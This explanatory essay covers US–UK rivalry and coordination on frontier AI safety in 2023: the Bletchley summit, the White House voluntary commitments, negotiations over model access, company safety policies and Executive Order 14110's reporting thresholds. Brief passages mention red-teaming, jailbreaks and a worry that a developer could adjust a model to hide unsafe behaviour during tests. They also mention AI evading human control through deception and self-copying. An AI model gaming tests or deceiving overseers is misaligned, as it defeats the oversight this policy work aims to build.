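# How the United States and the United Kingdom Competed and Cooperated to Lead on Frontier AI Safety in Late 2023

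## Britain's bid to lead on AI safety and its dependence on American companies

In the second half of 2023 the British and American governments both tried to lead the international response to the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Britain did so mainly by hosting an international conference, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States obtained voluntary promises from AI companies, issued an executive order (a presidential instruction to federal agencies) two days before the summit opened, and announced a national AI safety institute during the summit. The two countries are close allies and shared much of this work, but they also competed for some of the same things. People still disagree about whether the American moves helped the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, or pushed him aside.

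Britain came to AI safety fairly late. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a "pro-innovation" strategy in 2022 in which ministers asked existing regulators to govern the uses of AI lightly and left the underlying technology alone. The strategy began to look insufficient after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Frontier AI, red-teaming and pre-deployment testing

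The British government chose the term "frontier AI" to set the summit's scope. Its discussion paper for delegates, *Frontier AI*, defines the term as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition depends on "today's" models, the frontier moves, and a model that was on it in November 2023 is now far behind. The law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on Emerging Processes* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples at the time, and contrasted them with narrow AI such as a chess program. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction also allowed the summit to cover some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

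In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system fail or do harm, to find its flaws. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Britain's AI safety institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025.

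In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer releases it. The same institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra in this way. Two people with knowledge of the test told TIME that it found no significant new risks (*Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025). The GPT-5 work combined both kinds of testing, which is common. A government that wants to do either kind on an unreleased model needs the developer to give it access.

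### How Sunak came to seek the role

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met three company heads at Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and quotes Sunak calling Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion" on safeguards. According to TIME, which cites two people who knew about the meeting, Sunak surprised his visitors after polite talk about economic opportunity by turning to the dangers and asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit and got each of them to agree to let British officials see new models before release.

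One detail in that account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the declaration became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Perhaps the three men had already signed it and Sunak knew, or perhaps TIME's sources conflated two conversations. Either way, Sunak was asking about extreme risks before newspapers covered them heavily, which is evidence against the idea that he simply followed the headlines.

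He then took the plan to Washington. On 7 June, the day before his press conference with President Biden, his office announced the summit in the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 June the two leaders issued a joint economic plan, published by the UK government as *The Atlantic Declaration*, in which the United States welcomed the summit and promised "to attend at a high level", without specifying who would go. At the press conference, Sunak said the two had agreed to work together on AI safety. Biden's opening remarks, transcribed in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), listed AI with semiconductors and quantum computing but did not mention the summit.

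Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the request for Biden's backing as a sign that Britain was the junior partner. That is partly fair, but any host of a summit on frontier AI would have made the same request, because the American government was the only one with real authority over most of the developers.

Why should a medium-sized country lead at all? Sunak's government gave several reasons in June, and they vary in strength.

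- Britain ranked third in AI, behind the United States and China, with a sector that employed 50,000 people and contributed £3.7 billion to the economy.
- Outside the European Union it could act faster. Sunak told the Washington press conference that Britain could now regulate technologies like AI "more quickly and flexibly".
- It was spending money. In Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, the prime minister said that the £100 million for his expert taskforce was more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety.
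- The companies were already there. Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in the city.

Sunak's argument that Britain could move quickly became less convincing within months. In his London speech on 12 June, he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. By late October he was arguing against any rush to regulate, and during the summit his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. Sunak said a government has to understand what the models can do before it can write rules for them. That is reasonable, but it meant that the government moved quickly to build a testing team and arrange a conference and did not legislate.

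*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), from the independent London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, offered a better reason for Britain to lead. It suggested that Britain could act as a broker between the United States, China, the European Union and the big technology companies. Britain's influence would rest at first on its ability to bring people together and set an example. It would not need a large AI industry for this role, but the others would have to take part.

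Sunak had mixed motives and didn't hide them. His London speech is mostly about growth, one of his five stated priorities, and its central line is that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Brexit was also in the background. In Washington he raised, unprompted, the question of what kind of partner Britain would be after leaving the EU, and a BBC reporter asked him whether the new economic plan amounted to an admission that he had failed to get a trade deal. Biden's endorsement of the summit gave him a useful result to take back to Britain. This doesn't show that his concern about safety was insincere, but it does mean that credit for the summit mattered a good deal to him and that he had reason to protect it.

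### The summit and the road to it

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a joint statement at Bletchley Park, the estate where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. In the statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research into the risks. The text created no binding duties. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) named South Korea as host of a small virtual summit within six months and France as host of an in-person meeting a year later.

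Biden did not attend, and Vice President Kamala Harris went in his place on the second day only. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only head of government from another G7 country to attend. Before the event, The Independent reported that Downing Street had to deny that world leaders were snubbing the summit. In *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*, Harris's press secretary presented the trip as a way to advance the Biden administration's own "global leadership" on AI (Allen, 2023). The trip included a major speech in London the day before Harris went to Bletchley.

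The main events ran as follows in 2023:

- 7 June: Sunak's office announces the summit.
- 8 June: Biden and Sunak issue the Atlantic Declaration in Washington.
- 12 June: Sunak says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic will give Britain "early or priority access" to models.
- 18 June: in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers name the taskforce's chair.
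- 21 July: seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- 24 August: ministers announce the venue and dates in the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*.
- 4 September: the UK government publishes five objectives for the summit.
- 12 September: eight more companies join the White House commitments, for the total of 15 given in The American Presidency Project's *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*.
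- 19 September: ministers report to Parliament on their preparations in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
- 22 September: Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden presents the summit to the UN General Assembly, as told in UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.
- 26 October: Sunak announces a British AI safety institute.
- 26 October: the White House confirms that Harris will attend the summit.
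- 30 October: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 1 November: the summit opens, and the British government publishes the Bletchley Declaration.
- 1 November: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tells the summit that the United States will create its own institute.
- 1 November: Harris gives her speech in London.
- 2 November: Harris attends the summit, and Sunak closes it.

### The imbalance

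Britain was a distant third in AI. The figures that Bloomberg News used to compare the countries came from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly statistical survey of the field. A later edition, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, covers 2023. It gives the British and Chinese totals for that year as ratios to the American one, so the two totals marked "about" below were calculated from those ratios.

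| Private investment in AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $47.4 billion | $67.2 billion |
| China | $13.4 billion | about $7.7 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |

American companies attracted nearly eleven times as much investment as British ones in 2022 and almost eighteen times as much in 2023, the year of Sunak's bid. A few very large deals can greatly change these totals. Anduril, an American defence company, raised $1.5 billion in a single round in 2022, about a third of what the whole British sector attracted that year. But that one American deal could be so large by comparison also shows that the British sector was too small to rival the American one.

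Who owned the AI companies mattered more than money. Of the three men at Downing Street in May, two ran American companies and the third, Hassabis, ran a London laboratory owned by Google. Sunak's government cited the presence of these firms as proof of British strength, and its June announcement of the summit also celebrated the American company Palantir's decision to base its European AI work in Britain. A good part of the evidence that Britain could lead therefore consisted of decisions that American boards had made and could reverse.

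Britain had limited power to make companies submit their models for testing. A government can compel a company that is based in its country or that depends on its market. TIME wrote that Britain had "minimal jurisdiction" over the most powerful developers. Britain had some market power but good reason not to use it, because the same companies could expand or withdraw an industry that ministers were counting on for growth. Sunak therefore had to ask for access, while Biden could order developers to report to Washington and did so on 30 October. TIME judged that the American institute might be better placed to secure access to the leading models on its own, "should it come to that".

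The guest list showed the same dependence. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry and related organisations at Bletchley, 20 of them headquartered in the United States.

Britain, however, put more public money into testing: £100 million, which TIME estimated was about ten times the American institute's budget. It also hired from DeepMind's London staff. American officials had the authority that British officials lacked, but for some time they did not have the people or the funds. This gave the two governments an obvious reason to work together, though each also had reason to worry about how much it needed the other.

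### What would count as competition, and what as coordination

Both governments repeatedly claimed to be leading. Sunak declared on 1 November that Britain was "once again leading the world", and on the same day the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) used the language of American leadership. These claims are almost worthless as evidence of rivalry, because governments make them about nearly everything. The two governments competed only where one gained, or tried to gain, something at the other's expense, and three such things were at stake.

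The two governments could compete for credit, for control of testing, and over the definition of "AI safety". One sign of competition for credit is a government timing or placing an announcement to draw attention away from its ally's, or claiming to be first at something the ally has just claimed. Control of testing matters more, and it covers which government's experts see an unreleased model first, who sets the terms, and whether either side seeks access that the other can't have. If one government works to have "AI safety" mean mainly catastrophic dangers, and the other works to have it include bias, fraud and disinformation as well, they are competing over what everyone else's laws and budgets will be for.

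Showing that the two governments coordinated also requires firmer evidence than friendly remarks. Advance notice is evidence if one government shared its plans early enough for the other to object or adjust, and it is stronger evidence if either did adjust. An unnamed official's later assurance is weaker evidence than a document written beforehand. A shared text is stronger evidence the more it commits its signatories to do. The Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence that they agreed on what safety means, since it affirms the importance of addressing privacy and bias in one paragraph and singles out frontier models in the next, and a government could sign it while holding either view. Divided labour is the most demanding test, because each side must do part of the work and rely on the other's results. Two institutes that run the same tests on the same model without exchanging findings do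 not meet it.

A single act can be both cooperative and competitive. A government may tell its ally about an announcement months ahead and still use it to take the headlines. Both motives were already present in June 2023. The two countries issued the Atlantic Declaration together, though it promised little on AI beyond attendance at Britain's planned summit, and four days later Sunak told a London audience that Britain should be the home of AI safety regulation.

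## What AI companies promised Washington and London

Less than six weeks after Sunak's London speech, the White House reached its own agreement with the three laboratories he had named and four other companies. Both governments had begun by inviting company heads to talks in May. Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that month, and the White House later credited her meeting with producing the American commitments. Neither government's agreement had legal force. The companies made promises to Washington about their own conduct and agreed to let British government experts examine their models.

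### The White House commitments

The first seven companies made their promises on 21 July. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

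The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full July text, contains eight commitments. It names nobody to check them, so the last column below shows what an outsider could find out without help. "Weights" are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Models covered | What an outsider could check |
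|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test, with outside experts, for help with weapons or cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias | Major public releases in scope | The company's own published account |
| 2. Sharing information | Join a forum that develops safety standards and can pass on news of dangers | No particular models | Membership, but not what members tell each other |
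| 3. Protecting weights | Limit access to staff who need it, guard against insiders, store weights securely | Unreleased models in scope | Only what the company discloses |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find unsafe behaviour, or add AI to existing bug bounties | Systems in scope | The published terms of the scheme |
| 5. Labelling | Put a watermark or record of origin on AI-made audio and visual content, and build a detection tool | Public systems in scope that appear after the labelling system exists | The output itself |
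| 6. Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on fairness | Significant new public releases in scope | The reports |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Support work on bias, privacy and child protection | No particular models | Very little, since the text sets no measure |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI for climate, cancer and cyber defence, and training for workers | No particular models | Very little, for the same reason |

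The July promises about particular models applied only to those "in scope", meaning generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model the public could use that summer was therefore exempt. A company could also release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it or report on it.

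A scope limited to models stronger than GPT-4 would have covered almost nothing from the September group, because companies such as Adobe and Salesforce were not about to overtake it. Presumably for that reason, the September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models stronger than the company's own previous best. It is looser in other places. Companies would red-team and share information only in ways consistent with privacy law, regulations and their contracts, and would consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

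Neither version committed companies to holding back a model that did badly in testing, or to letting the American government test a model before release. Each company would choose its own outside testers, who were to be "independent domain experts". Companies would "engage closely with governments", but only "as appropriate".

Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments "real" and "concrete". Some of them are concrete enough to check, such as the promise to run a bounty scheme. But Claims Journal (2023) pointed out within days that the promises of outside oversight did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In its July text, the administration described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them only until regulation covered the same issues. In November,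 Harris (2023) called them a "minimum" baseline in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What Britain knew about them

The White House's July fact sheet lists the UK among 20 governments that the administration had already consulted about the commitments. It adds that the United States wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Britain's leadership in hosting the summit, Japan's leadership of the G7's talks on AI, and India's chairing of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. In September, the White House repeated the list and said that the commitments "complement" the summit.

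This is written evidence of coordination from three months before the event, which makes it better than a reassurance offered afterwards. But the evidence is limited, because an alphabetical list of 20 countries does not show when British officials saw the text, whether they objected to anything, or whether their views carried more weight than those of the other countries listed.

The dates are more persuasive. The seven companies made their promises in July, 103 days before the summit opened and a month before British ministers announced its venue or dates. The promises can't have been an attempt to take headlines from the summit, whatever one makes of the executive order's timing.

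The White House did, however, want its list of commitments to have influence abroad. In July it promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and Biden's October order told officials to encourage other countries to support similar commitments. *Large language models* (2023), the transcript of a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, records Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which is based in Britain, saying on the afternoon of 12 September that the White House would announce his company's commitments "in a few hours' time". He was giving evidence beside Ian Hogarth, who led Sunak's taskforce. Stability AI was therefore making safety promises to the American government, though it was not one of the three laboratories that had promised Britain access.

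Another witness at the hearing, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, had been urging Britain to work with Canada on AI and security because he expected Washington to ignore either country if it acted alone. The consultation over the commitments is weak evidence against his prediction.

### "Early or priority access"

Sunak announced the access promise in June in a single sentence, with no terms beyond "research and safety purposes". Because the promise was for "early or priority access", a company could wait until after a launch, give British researchers access before other outsiders, and still claim to have kept its word.

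According to TIME, officials had negotiated that wording with the laboratories but had not settled the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the promise meant. It could have meant any of three things:

- The companies would hand over the weights, so that officials could study the inside of a model as well as its answers.
- The companies would move models onto government computers secure enough for officials to ask about classified subjects, such as nuclear secrets.
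- The companies would send a link to a model on their own computers, where their staff might be able to watch the tests.

Britain asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and if one government had them, others would ask, including some that were not democracies. The companies had also spent millions of dollars to keep hostile actors from stealing models. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and, TIME reported, privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

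TIME's account places the strain in the weeks after the June speech, but the talks went on for longer. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023), citing a Financial Times report of 29 September, described officials as still negotiating to examine the internal operations of the companies' models. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, drawing on the same report, listed model weights among the things Britain wanted. More than three months after Sunak announced the deal, and less than five weeks before his summit, the two sides had not agreed on what it covered.

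They eventually settled on the third option, with safeguards. Some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass, so the companies agreed not to log the government's testing or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models and used stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the British institute, told TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice on that virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

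This was a sensible bargain for both sides, but it depended on trust because Britain had no legal power to inspect the companies' servers for logs. Britain also gave up, for the time being, a kind of research that needs model weights. Irving said the institute would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

### The safety policies published for Bletchley

In September, Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), by MIRI, an American research institute that is deeply pessimistic about advanced AI, lists the seven companies that received the request. The same seven had made commitments at the White House in July. Six published their policies on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI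 companies publish safety policies*. Inflection's policy appears with the others on the government's collection page, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

The government issued its own guide on the same day, almost identically titled: the UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). It describes nine areas that a good policy might cover and states openly where most of them came from. Six are areas that "many leading companies committed to in July 2023", which means at the White House. They match Washington's first seven commitments, with information sharing and public reporting merged into one. Britain left out the eighth, on cancer and climate, and added three areas:

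- **Responsible capability scaling.** A company decides in advance what test results would show an unacceptable risk and which safeguards it would add at each level, and it prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready.
- **Misuse.** A company watches for harmful use of its model after release and prepares for the worst cases.
- **Training data.** A company audits what goes into a model and removes material likely to give it dangerous abilities.

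The first of these fills the largest gap in the American text, which had nothing about stopping. Britain also put less emphasis on societal risks. Washington's seventh commitment is about research on "societal risks", and its heading names bias, discrimination and privacy. The British version is headed "Prioritising Research on Risks Posed by AI" and mentions social impacts only further down. This small change is what one would expect from a government whose summit was about frontier AI.

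Britain did not require any of this. The guide calls itself a "potential menu", and ministers were "not suggesting or mandating" any combination of policies. The stated purpose of publication was to show how companies were "putting into practice voluntary AI safety commitments". The White House had not asked for a progress report on the promises it collected, and Britain now asked the same companies for something close to one.

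MIRI's reviewer thought most of the requests were fine but argued that company policies could not address some key priorities at all. Hogarth had raised a related worry in September, when he told the Communications and Digital Committee that companies were making an "earnest attempt to mark their own homework" and that this could not continue. Each company still described itself in the published policies, but outsiders could now at least compare the companies' answers.

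In a rapid review, fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, divided the British guide into 42 practices. They gave each of the six companies two points for every practice its policy clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure. Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points and Meta last with 48%. Only Anthropic had published a capability scaling policy. No company had invited outsiders to examine its training data, and none did particularly well at sharing information with governments. The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good practices but a short document would score badly. Amazon, whose response was brief, may have lost some points this way.

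### How well the companies kept their word

The fullest check on the American commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came two years after the first signatures. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, nearly all taken from their text, and applied them to 16 companies: the 15 original signatories and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

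The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Six companies appear both in this study and in the review of the British policies:

| Company | Britain's 42 practices, policies of October 2023 (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | White House commitments, evidence to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
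| Anthropic | 82% | 80% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 75% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 73% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 83% |
| Amazon | 58% | 67% |
| Meta | 48% | 67% |

The two scales differ, so a higher score in one column than in the other doesn't mean that a company improved. But the same four companies lead on both, which suggests that how seriously a company took documenting safety mattered more than which government asked.

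Labelling was the strongest area, with an average score of 92%, though much of that came from companies that passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that did make them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies had commercial reasons to cooperate on a common labelling standard, and anyone can inspect the result.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores don't prove that the 11 companies left their models unguarded. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, and there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. But the public could not tell whether the models were protected. It also could not tell whether a company did anything because of the White House that it wouldn't have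 done anyway, a limit that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

The 34% result for bounties on outside reports of flaws is harder to excuse, because a company that wants such reports has good reason to advertise for them. Transformer's shorter 2024 check, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, helps to explain the result. OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, and those at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get around a model's safeguards. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the commitment's wording was so loose that such a scheme "arguably complies". Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments specifically mention that danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to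 self-copying.

### Whether one bargain weakened the other

The two governments were making overlapping requests of the same few companies, and a company could in principle have used its promise to one as a reason to refuse the other. This is most likely to have happened in the dispute over weights. In the third White House commitment, companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to restrict them to people "whose job function requires it". They made that promise in July, while Britain was trying to obtain weights, and its wording would have given them strong grounds to refuse. But the reasons TIME reported, concerns about property, precedent and theft, would have been enough without it. There is also no sign that American officials had Britain in mind, so if the commitment did hurt Britain's case, it was probably by accident.

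On the published policies, Washington influenced London. Britain could ask for detail in October because Washington had settled the basic list of safety practices in July, so officials did not have to argue again over whether to include red-teaming or bug bounties. Transformer reported that Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon executive, told an American audience in 2024 that the White House commitments had become a foundation for work "with governments globally". Amazon had an interest in praising the commitments because they were voluntary, but the British guide supports his claim.

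The companies gave Britain less on the requests that went beyond the American list. Three of the six lost most of their points on capability scaling, and Anthropic, the top scorer, lost most of its points on training data, which it seems to have misread as a question about users' data. Some lag was natural because these ideas were newer. A less flattering possibility is that the companies had prepared answers for Washington and adapted them for London.

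Access to models was the only thing Britain obtained that the American commitments did not include, and it has little effect on the American scorecard. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had earned the point for sharing information with government, which Wang and colleagues awarded for agreements the two companies had signed with the American institute. Google did not earn it, even though British testers had examined its Gemini Ultra model before release. Neither Google nor the British government had made that test public.

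## Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023

In July the companies had promised to engage with governments only "as appropriate", which left them to decide what to tell the US government. On 30 October Biden removed some of this discretion by signing an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department what they were building, how they protected it and what their safety tests had found. The order also gave federal agencies more than a hundred other tasks, on discrimination, jobs, privacy, health care, visas and other subjects. The full text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long.

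An executive order cannot give federal departments powers over private companies that Congress has not already granted, so Biden had to base the reporting duty on an old law. The next president can also cancel an order with a signature, and Biden's successor cancelled this one less than fifteen months later.

### What developers had to report

The law was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could obtain what it needed from industry in an emergency. In section 4.2 of the order, Biden used it to tell the Secretary of Commerce to require reports within 90 days from anyone developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The reports had to cover:

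- any current or planned training of such a model, and the physical and digital protections around the training;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything.

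Companies would eventually have to report red-teaming results based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-copying. This list is close to the one companies had accepted in July, but without bias.

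In *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (2024), Alan Charles Raul and Alexandra Mushka, two lawyers at Sidley Austin, describe the tests as mandatory. The order's wording gives them only weak support, at least for the period before NIST's guidance, because companies had to report the results of "any" tests. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had no results to report, and section 4.2 contains no separate instruction to run the test.

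### Which models and clusters the order covered

A dual-use foundation model, as Biden defined it, had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means that it learned from raw material, for example by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling the answers.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
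- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The text gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous abilities.

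The last condition is hard to apply before a model is trained, because the company can't be sure what the model will be able to do. The company does know roughly how much computation it intends to use, and Biden set compute thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in a single data centre joined by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

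An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Dividing the model threshold by the cluster threshold gives the time that the smallest reportable cluster would need to train the smallest reportable model:

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No real training run reaches the theoretical top speed, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, a company with such a cluster could train a covered model in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Because companies had to report these clusters, Washington would know which of them could train a covered model before they did so. A company with a cluster half as fast would not have had to report the cluster and could still have trained a covered model in about 58 days, but it would then have had to report the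 model.

Biden set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of viruses. The European Union was finishing its comprehensive AI Act in the same months and, as Raul and Mushka note, settled on 10²⁵ operations for the general-purpose models it would regulate most strictly. The table applies these figures to a cluster that only just qualified under the American order.

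| Threshold | Operations | Training time at full theoretical speed | Training time at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, most models | 10²⁶ | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1.2 days | 2.9 days |
| Executive order, biological models | 10²³ | 17 minutes | 42 minutes |

The biological threshold doesn't fit well with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences has not learned from "broad data" and has little use outside biology, so it hardly seems to meet that definition. Biden's temporary rule still covered such models because it applied the reporting duty to "any model" over the threshold. The Commerce Department later planned to handle biological models through a separate survey.

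The threshold for everything else was very high. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which ran the reporting scheme, estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. In its proposal for a permanent reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), it said the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The July commitments had also exempted every model on the market. In both cases the White House was trying to act before the next generation of models arrived. This made some sense for the order, because developers had to report their plans as well as their finished models.

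### Biden's claim that companies would have to prove safety

Before signing the order, Biden told an audience in the East Room that he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before anyone used them. He added that companies would have to tell the government about their large systems and share "rigorous independent test results" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*).

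The order did not require companies to prove that a model was safe before releasing it. Such a requirement needs a standard of proof, an official who decides whether the company has met it, and a power to stop the release if it has not, as in American drug regulation. Section 4.2 had none of these. A developer had to report its test results but could then release the model, even if the results were alarming. The tests did not have to be independent, and before NIST issued its guidance, they were whatever tests "the company has conducted".

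Biden's second sentence, about telling the government and sharing results, is much closer to the order's text than his first. He may only have been speaking loosely, but he exaggerated the feature that would have set the United States furthest apart from Britain. If Washington had required proof of safety before release, it would have been running the world's only licensing system for frontier AI, and Britain's voluntary testing would have looked minor beside it. Biden instead obtained a right to read companies' own accounts of their models. British officials had a promise, not backed by law, that they could examine the models themselves. Either government would have benefited from adding the other's arrangement to its own.

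However, the order contained no plan for sharing the reports. The Commerce Department said it would treat them as confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. British testers could not expect to see what developers had told the US government about the models they were preparing to examine.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

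The Act is best known for letting presidents require companies to fill government orders first. Trump used it for ventilators during the pandemic, and both he and Biden used it to speed up vaccine production. The Commerce Department relied on a second power in the Act, which lets a president demand information and reports, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

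In the 2024 proposal, the government noted that makers of aircraft, tanks, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products. It argued that it therefore needed to know how many American companies could make the most capable models, and whether those models were reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone. It said it also needed to know whether an enemy could disable or steal the models, and what dangerous abilities the developers had found, because adversaries might use similar models.

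Ashley Mehra, a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) that Biden had exceeded his powers. She accepted that the Act's language on gathering information is broad, but noted that a president may use it only to carry out the Act's purposes, which are about securing supplies. Earlier presidents had applied the Act to things the country was short of, such as minerals and synthetic fuel, whereas AI was not in short supply. She thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation. She also suggested that judges might apply the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in a statute that does not clearly grant it.

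Mehra presents the labelling of AI content and the reduction of discrimination as grounds for the reporting duty, but the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The stated aim of section 4.2, which contains the duty, is the availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. Her suggestion that the costs might be economically significant is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

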